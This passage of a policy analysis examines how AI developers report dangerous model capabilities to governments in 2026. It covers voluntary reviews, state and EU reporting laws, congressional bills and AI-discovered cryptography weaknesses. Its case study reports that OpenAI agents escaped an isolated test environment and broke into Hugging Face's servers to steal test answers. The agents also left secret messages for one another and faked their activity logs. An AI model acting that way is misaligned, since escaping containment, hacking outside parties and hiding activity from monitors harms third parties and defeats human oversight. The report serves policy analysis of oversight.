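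The framework also has no process for publicly reporting harm that a model causes before its release. Axios pointed out this omission after an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, the kind of event officials would most want to hear about early.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed further voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

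The accord covers companies that the secret framework may not, including Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models. Auditors could also see a model during internal use, before any pre-release review begins. But companies must hire them a month before the standards are due, and each company chooses its own auditor. Like the assessors already inside Anthropic and OpenAI, auditors may need the company's permission to warn officials.

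### Whether the threat of an order produces more reports

The earlier example of the choice to report assumed that only a developer that reported a capability risked restrictions. The Fable 5 case shows that a developer can also face an order because somebody else goes to the government. Let C be the cost of an order, r the chance of one if the developer reports, and s the chance if it stays silent. With D, p and F as before, reporting is cheaper when

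D − p × F < (s − r) × C

The left side is the delay cost of 50 minus the expected penalty of 30, or 20. If an order costs 200, reporting is worthwhile only if staying silent makes an order more than ten percentage points more likely than reporting does.

| Chance of an order after reporting | Chance after silence | Cost of an order | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
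| 20% | 20% | 200 | 90 | 70 | Silence |
| 20% | 20% | 400 | 130 | 110 | Silence |
| 10% | 40% | 200 | 70 | 110 | Reporting |
| 30% | 10% | 200 | 110 | 50 | Silence |

If developers face the same risk of an order whether or not they report dangerous capabilities, making the order twice as damaging does not change whether they report. The threat of an order encourages reporting only if officials are visibly more lenient with companies that come forward.

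Developers had little evidence of this in the summer of 2026. Anthropic had announced its plans and let the government test its safeguards, and still lost its best models for 19 days. OpenAI had done much the same and accepted a 13-day delay. Neither company had kept quiet, so their cases don't show how officials would have treated one that had. A developer might conclude that friendly relations with the White House protect it better than early reports do. A source familiar with the framework told Axios that it depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

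Much of the companies' later conduct suggests that they were disclosing more. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to models and safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and its threat reports before publication. It also invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks. In the following weeks OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped test environments and hacked outside organizations, as The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* noted. Late in the year the two companies told the government about weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA then reportedly asked them to pause their cryptography research.

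It is harder to say that the threat caused any of this, because both companies had cooperated with the government before 12 June, Anthropic made its promises while settling the dispute, and organizations that a model has attacked may find out without being told. The best direct evidence is Ramkumar's report that executives said skipping the voluntary review would be risky, especially if safety concerns arose later. Fear seems to keep companies in the review, but a company can take part by submitting a nearly finished model.

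A developer that responded by testing less would be hard to detect, because outsiders rarely learn of tests a company decided not to run. The Atlantic Council analysis warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if it can lead to enforcement. This is a prediction, but it follows from the same incentives shown in the table.

The effect probably differs between public and internal models. A developer gains little by avoiding tests of a product that Amazon, its rivals and thousands of customers can test. The threat of an order gives it a reason to find the jailbreaks first. If only its own staff use a model, outsiders are unlikely to make the discovery, and the chance of an order after silence is close to zero. In the last row of the table, where silence is also the safer course, the developer loses less than half as much by keeping quiet as by reporting.

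### Discretion or published thresholds

Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, argues that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI. He told a cybersecurity conference in August that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours" after completing its process. Discretion also lets officials respond to a danger nobody had listed, and secret tests prevent developers from training a model on the questions.

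Critics say this discretion already amounts to licensing. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person told Axios after the Fable 5 letter, calling the result a "de-facto licensing regime". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used nearly the same phrase to Semafor and called the arrangement more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Lawfare was still describing it as de facto licensing in October. No general licensing law exists, and the government has restricted only a few models. For those models, however, official agreement worked like a licence, because the developer could not release or keep selling its product freely without it.

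Secrecy can also reduce the number of warnings. Semafor reported that some companies that missed the August briefing may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. A vague threshold could instead lead a cautious company to ask about a model that a clear rule would have excluded, but asking reveals the model to the same government that may restrict it.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, proposes publishing thresholds while keeping assessment methods classified, which answers much of Cairncross's objection. Export rules for encryption long worked this way, with published thresholds such as key length in bits. Officials could likewise publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review and keep the test questions secret. De Mooy accepts that a simple threshold based on training computation would miss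 gains from later training and would let companies design models to stay just below it. She therefore wants capability tests alongside it and a power to update the criteria.

She also wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. A firm deadline would reduce D, the cost of delay, and written criteria would help a developer estimate r. The security experts' open letter made a related request for enforcement with "appropriate time given to remediate", as Defense One (2026) reported. Anthropic and its partners are drafting a scale that rates jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to discover. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's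 comparison tests are right.

Even with published thresholds, an alarming report would still have consequences for the company that made it, so the Atlantic Council analysis recommends that the thresholds for review not depend on what companies volunteer. Under its proposal, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, continuing harm before suspending a widely used model and notify congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. These limits could slow the response to a real emergency, because evidence of harm may arrive only after an attack has begun. The administration could adopt many of the limits itself, but a later president could easily drop them, so the analysis asks Congress to write them into law.

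## Laws that require developers to report

Executive Order 14409 lets developers choose whether to show the government a model. An earlier order from President Biden, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required the largest developers to report to the Commerce Department. Several states and the European Union have since passed their own reporting laws. Most of these laws require an urgent report only after something has gone badly wrong, so a developer that discovers a dangerous ability can often wait weeks or months to tell officials without breaking the law.

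### The order of October 2023

The White House's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required some companies to report their training plans, who held their models' weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. It applied to companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications), or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences.

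Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, instead of asking Congress for a new law. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, contrasted the act's focus on defence with the order's much wider concerns, which included discrimination and lost jobs.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security first surveyed developers in January 2024. That September, it proposed a permanent system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have reported every quarter on models above the threshold and on very large computing clusters, including their plans for the next six months, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The bureau would then have sent follow-up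 questions. The reports would also have covered cybersecurity and the results of dangerous-capability tests (WorldECR, *Commerce proposes new rules to monitor advanced AI capabilities*, 2024). A company that failed to report could have faced criminal prosecution (Arnold & Porter, 2024).

The six-month outlook mattered because a large training run can fit between two quarterly reports. The proposed rule covered clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, it would take 29 days.

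Test results would have reached the government more slowly than plans. If a developer had found a dangerous ability at a random point in a quarter, its next report would have been 45 days away on average. Anthropic gave notice of Mythos Preview within 33 days, though no law required it to. The rule would have been useful mainly for requiring reports from developers less willing to volunteer them.

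It never took effect. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He could remove the duty by executive order because Biden had created it that way.

### Computing power as a trigger

The 10²⁶ threshold outlived the order, and state legislators copied it. A developer can estimate beforehand whether a training run will cross it:

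operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token of text, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³), or 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just under the threshold. Another trillion tokens would take it just over.

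The best argument for basing the requirement on computing power is that it is easy to calculate. A company knows whether the law covers it before it spends money on training, and an official who knows how many chips the company has can roughly check the answer. By contrast, nobody can say what a model will score on a hacking test before the model is finished.

But a model's abilities can jump without a sudden increase in computing. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Turning V3 into R1 added comparatively little. An American company that built R1 in the same way would have had nothing to report under the main threshold.

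A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as methods improve. Even at the slowest rate Barnett cited, a threefold improvement a year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later.

The threshold also does not distinguish between models of similar size that behave very differently. The unreleased OpenAI model that carried out most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to the public. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI had trained the unreleased model for persistence and for working with other agents.

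Computing power is a poor way to decide when companies should report, though it is reasonable for choosing which ones to watch. California's law at least requires a state department to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to change the definition of a frontier model.

### The duties now in law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. There are four kinds of incident:

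- Someone tampers with a model's weights, steals them or gains unauthorized access to them, and this causes death or injury.
- A model contributes materially to a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without supervision or escaping control.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
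- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a model like Mythos Preview, the theft clause would not require the developer to report it until someone was hurt. In the opening example, a theft on day 90 cut the warning time to 30 days. Officials would need to hear of such a theft at once, but this law does not require that.

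Discovering that a model has a dangerous ability does not count as any kind of incident under the law. The legislature found that prompt incident reports would help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerged, but it defined incidents mostly by the harm they cause. A large developer must disclose such an ability in two other documents if its assessments identify a catastrophic risk. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of those assessments and their results. Every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

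Quarterly reporting could be slow. For Mythos Preview, a summary due at the end of the calendar quarter would have arrived by 31 March, 35 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model widely and two days after Axios reported the company's private warnings.

The summary would also have gone to California's government rather than the federal government. SB 53 expressly allows the state to share incident reports and employees' disclosures with the federal government. It does not list internal-use summaries among the material the state may share, and it allows only staff with a specific need to know to see them. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) criticizes state limits on sharing such assessments because the assessments are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security.

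New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says that a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to require a report within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developer fees, will enforce the law and can issue detailed rules. This rulemaking power may let New York adapt faster than a state that has to amend a statute.

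Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. Developers must report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as closely following the other two laws but adding mandatory independent audits, which begin in 2028. Developers must send a redacted audit report to both state bodies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor might notice a dangerous ability that the company had played down, but because the audits are annual, this could happen many months late.

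The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold or will meet it. Officials can therefore learn about a model before it is finished, but the notice concerns its size rather than its abilities. The developer must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code also requires developers to submit a detailed report on a model's capabilities around the time of release.

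| Law | What requires an urgent report | Who receives it | Deadline | Dangerous ability found before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Summary of internal-use risks every three months; public summary at release |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Reasonable belief in an incident | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Quarterly summary of internal-use risks |
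| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Reasonable belief in an incident | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk | Internal-use assessments; annual audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A serious incident | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Notice of the model's size within two weeks; report on its abilities around release |

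New York and Illinois require reports sooner than California does, within 72 hours, but use the same definition of an incident. The shorter deadline does not help if that definition excludes the event officials most need to hear about.

### Fines and the cost of delay

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, and only the attorney general can sue for the money. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes a similar civil penalty in New York, also limited to $1 million for a first violation. The smallest company that California counts as large takes in $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day of its revenue.

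A week's delay can cost a leading developer far more than a $1 million fine. If a developer earns $20 billion a year and expects a new model to add 10% to that, each week of delay costs it about $38 million. By the earlier formula, the fine cannot make reporting the cheaper choice in this case, even if the state is certain to discover the violation.

The European Commission can impose much larger fines. It can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company, 3% is $600 million, so reporting is cheaper than not reporting once the chance of the full fine exceeds about 6%.

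The comparison matters only if a report leads to a delay. SB 53 does not empower California to hold back a model, so a developer might expect to carry on after filing its summary unless other officials learn of the contents and intervene. After the withdrawal of Fable 5, no developer could dismiss that risk. A company that breaks the law may also face bad publicity as well as fines. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that stays silent about an ability is therefore in a safer legal position than one that denies that its model has it.

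None of this makes a company test more. California requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk, which gives a developer an incentive to assess less, for the reasons Polinsky and Shavell described. Arnold and Llerena would both set minimum standards for the assessments and require companies to report them.

### Employees as a second channel

Officials can also learn of a danger from the people who work on the model. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for warning the state attorney general or a federal authority, and from signing contracts that would prevent such warnings. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law's other provisions.

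This channel suits early warning better than the duty to report incidents, because people can use it before anyone has been hurt. They can also use it to report directly to the federal government. A researcher who saw a model write working attacks on hospital software, and knew that colleagues were about to release it without safeguards, could tell a federal agency that day.

The law gives these employees fairly strong protection in court. Once they show that their warning probably contributed to a dismissal or other reprisal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action even without the warning. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

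California's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who accidentally discovers a model's hacking ability while improving a programming product may not qualify, though the state's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations. Someone who reports a new ability must also judge whether it poses a "specific and substantial danger", which is hard if the company says its safeguards will work.

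New York left whistleblower protections out of the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois included them in its own legislation.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The laws faced their first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability in an environment it believed was isolated, with the usual safeguards off. The models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the hacking test. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private collections of code, much of it within 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

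Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity inside its network. The following day its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and the two companies realized they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July.

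It is less clear when the US government learned of OpenAI's involvement. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* quoted an unnamed person as saying that OpenAI had been in contact with the government since learning of the breach. A spokesperson confirmed that the company had talked to law enforcement and other authorities but gave no date. If both accounts are right, officials probably learned of it on 20 July or soon after.

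By that measure OpenAI was very quick, but its technical report, published in late August, showed that staff had seen related warning signs nearly two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the first break-in |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission | 46 before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the test continue | 14 before |
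| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software store, and shuts it down | 6 before |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | 4 before |
| 11 July | Agents first break into Hugging Face's systems | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | 5 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its models to the breach and tells Hugging Face | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 after |

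If late May counts as the discovery, the harm came on day 46 and the government probably learned of the danger on about day 55, so the warning time was about minus nine days. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the significance of messages that agents had been leaving one another. Part of the disclosure lag therefore arose inside the company, between the people who saw the behaviour and those who could have recognised the danger.

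Outsiders cannot fully check this account. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that OpenAI gave two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, records covering only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

### Which duties applied

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could have applied.

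Arnold and Llerena had gone through that clause in July. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, or might simply have used every available means to solve the task. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest requirement to satisfy was that the behaviour demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

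The state's conclusion was defensible on 10 August but looked much weaker by the end of the month, because the case for deception became stronger after the hearing. In late August METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. An attack by hundreds of cooperating agents that their developer failed to stop is fairly good evidence that the risk of catastrophe had increased, though it does not settle the question.

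The uncertainty is a fault in the law, because OpenAI had to report only if the models had deceived someone, and officials needed a report to find that out. Even a compulsory report could have been very short, since SB 53 requires little more than the date, a brief description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena would instead have developers report before anyone is harmed, covering unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as hacking and biology, and security failures. A company dealing with an emergency could send a simple notice first and the details later.

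If the alert of 27 June had counted as an incident under a broader definition, a shorter deadline than California's would also have been needed. California's 15-day limit would have allowed OpenAI to report it on 12 July, a day after the break-in began. Under the 72-hour limit in New York and Illinois, OpenAI would have had to report it by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. That might have given officials enough time to ask OpenAI to stop the tests. Stopping them would not have required repairs to anyone's software. If the reporting period had started in late May, either deadline would have been early enough.

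The Office of Emergency Services replied that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair objection to a rule that would send a small state office more routine alerts than it could handle. It is a weaker argument against reporting an agent that has left its test environment without permission, though such events turned out to be more common than most people had assumed. According to Mission Local, SB 53 also did not cover the cases of unauthorized access that Anthropic and Meta disclosed.

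European law probably didn't require OpenAI to report most of the attack either. The Next Web points out that the duty to report serious incidents applies once a developer has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that carried out most of the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released it on 9 July, two days before the break-in, so the duty might have covered its share of the attack if European officials considered the harm serious enough. The Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI, because its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August.

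Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Audits might have exposed the weak test environment, but an annual audit could easily have come too late. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, and after the attack they called for SB 53 to be stronger.

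State prosecutors did not need a reporting law to act. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later issued a subpoena. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for alleged public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta called the breach one of 80 known incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable", given how OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI company had found.

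The lawsuit may make developers contain their models better. Its effect on disclosure is harder to predict. Much of what the public knows about the attack comes from OpenAI's own report, so another company could conclude that it should publish less.

### Bills in Congress

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. As Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, the bill would let the government restrict or shut down risky models. The Department of Homeland Security would hold this power, and developers would have to report an incident within 15 days. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* lists penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million for other violations.

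The bill is rather poorly suited to the attack that prompted it. OpenAI announced its role one day after identifying it, so a 15-day deadline would not have sped up that disclosure. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing and, according to HotHardware, applies to companies that make the technology available to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it. If these company criteria apply to each system separately, the bill would not cover a model used only by its developer's own researchers.

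Two Senate proposals followed in the autumn. Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking by those agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Liability would give companies a strong reason to prevent attacks, but could also make them more reluctant to admit to one.

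A bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, S. 5601, would use the Pentagon's buying power instead. It would give large AI suppliers 72 hours to tell the Defense Department about any information, incident or development that presents an acute national security risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. That wording is broad enough to cover a newly discovered ability. But the duty would apply only to companies that hold or seek Pentagon contracts worth at least $100 million in total, and the Pentagon left Anthropic out of its agreements with AI companies in May. A developer in a dispute with the military could therefore be exempt even when it had something important to report.

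The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Moran introduced in June before the breach, is the proposal closest to an early-warning law. It would require developers to report dangerous capabilities as well as incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovery. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would have to report hacking abilities that threaten critical infrastructure, evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI, theft of weights, and attempts to evade human oversight. In the most serious cases, Commerce would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders.

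Under that bill, a report on the behaviour seen around 26 May could have been due by about 2 June, 39 days before the break-in. A discovery about Mythos Preview in early March would have required a report by mid-March. Both examples assume that the Commerce Department had already designated the model as covered by the law. Commerce would designate models by setting capability thresholds, and a research prototype known only to a few employees might not be on its list. Developers would also be reporting to the department that forced Fable 5 off the market, so they would have reason to interpret "discovery" as narrowly as the law allowed.

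## The encryption weaknesses found in 2026

No federal law in 2026 required developers to report that their models were getting better at the mathematics behind encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google reported it anyway. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the companies had been talking privately to the NSA and CAISI since the summer and had told them that progress was far faster than expected. The companies had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. Officials therefore learned of a dangerous ability while it was still developing, in models the public could not use.

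### From private reports to public advice

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly reported that researchers at each company, testing unreleased models "in recent months", had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say they told the government "promptly", but they are withholding their methods and the exact dates, so outsiders cannot calculate how long they took to report the weaknesses. The first reports, in the summer, may have concerned general progress, with the particular weaknesses coming later.

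The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and to continue it only through small teams that coordinate closely with the agency, according to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. Reuters reported pauses in October and November, but VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. AFP wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) that the joint statement appeared to confirm that the two companies were still running encryption tests. These accounts are compatible if the pauses had ended by December or applied to research but not routine testing.

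| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| From the summer | Developers privately report fast progress to the NSA and CAISI |
| October and November | Reported pauses in research |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes separate papers on lattice cryptography |
| 2 December | The NSA urges an immediate move to new encryption, and eight technology companies endorse the advice |
| 3 December | The New York Times reports the request for a pause; a British official confirms a new discovery |
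| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that their models found the weaknesses |

The government knew of the problem for 71 days before it advised the public if the first private report came on the last day of summer, or 164 days if it came on the first. VandeHei writes that the warning still came sooner than the companies had expected, and that all three welcomed it.

### Post-quantum cryptography and the slow move to it

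Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key, and lets each prove its identity to the other. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the product may take longer than anyone can wait. Researchers have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer, which uses the physics of subatomic particles to process information, could reverse the calculations in common use.

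Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but uses different mathematical problems, which experts believe neither ordinary nor quantum computers can solve in a practical time. NIST published the main standards in 2024, including ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, which prove who issued a file or message. Both use problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Anthropic and OpenAI say the undisclosed weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

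Organizations often don't know where they use the old methods. US agencies warned in 2023 that cryptography is hidden inside purchased products, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Pushing Agencies for ‘Quantum-Readiness’ Roadmap*. Both ends of a connection have to support the new method, but some older devices lack the memory or processing power for it. The shortest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type.

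Hardware is the slowest part to upgrade. Many devices check that their software is genuine by using a key fixed at the factory. Owners may be unable to change this key and so have to replace the device, as gHale (2026) explains in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, which describes the NSA's advice. A security company quoted there said that 95% of the certificates it sees, the files that websites and other systems use to prove their identity, still rely on one older method and none are post-quantum. By contrast, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says about 70% of British internet traffic has post-quantum protection, according to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. The British figure probably reflects the method that browsers and large websites use to agree on keys, which their makers can change with an update.

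The migration to post-quantum cryptography had begun long before the AI findings. In 2022 President Biden set 2035 as the goal for federal systems. An executive order of June 2026 brought the deadline forward to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). In *M 26 15 Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the White House softens this somewhat by asking agencies to remove "as much quantum risk as feasible" by the end of 2030.

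| Organization and task | Target | Days after the NSA's warning |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers of new equipment for US national security systems | 1 January 2027 | 30 |
| Cloudflare, most critical systems | End of March 2027 | 119 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, their own systems | End of June 2027 | 210 |
| Google, its own systems | 2029 | Up to 1,125 |
| Federal agencies | End of 2030 | 1,490 |

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish several years later, and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had aimed for 2029. These companies run much of their own software and employ many engineers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) announced the government's own pilot project for the migration. The pilot has until the end of 2027 to finish. The full federal migration will take about ten times as long as the 150 days of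 repairs in the opening example.

### The findings that were already public

Anthropic had published cryptographic results twice before the joint statement. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that Anthropic researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The other was a new attack on a deliberately shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data once two computers share a key. Neither attack affected any system in use.

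On 30 November the company published a theoretical method for a quantum computer to solve problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than earlier quantum methods. The method is much slower than existing techniques at the key sizes people use, according to Asianet Newsable's *NSA Accelerates Move to Post Quantum Encryption for Critical Systems*. Anthropic said it had become somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run, but still ranked the two standards among the strongest available.

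Because the NSA issued its warning two days later, some reports presented it as a response to these papers. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reported that a US official had told the Wall Street Journal the warning concerned a different discovery, and the two companies have since confirmed this. The undisclosed weaknesses are a reason to abandon older methods, while the lattice papers are a reason for some caution about the new standards. A manager who confused the two might keep using the older methods until researchers had settled on something safer than the new standards.

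An outside analyst could have taken the July results as a sign that models were getting better at breaking codes. But judging how serious such results are takes expertise. In Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that anyone can check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the key. If a result only speeds up an attack, experts may have to check that the proof states the right theorem, even when a computer has verified it. Officials who receive a report of a faster attack therefore need mathematicians, and few agencies besides the NSA employ many.

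### Two official statements

The government published two statements on 2 December that seemed to contradict each other. In its own release, the NSA wrote that the AI discoveries, alongside quantum computing, presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, it wrote that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned.

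A security executive quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* argued that the two statements were "answering different questions". Spies can record encrypted messages now and read them years later, once they can break the encryption, so a message can be in danger today even though nobody can read it yet. The NSA says adversaries are already recording messages for this purpose.

The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test for this problem. Let S be the number of years for which data must stay secret, M the number of years an organization needs to replace its encryption, and B the number of years until an adversary can break the old kind. Some of the data is exposed if

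S + M > B

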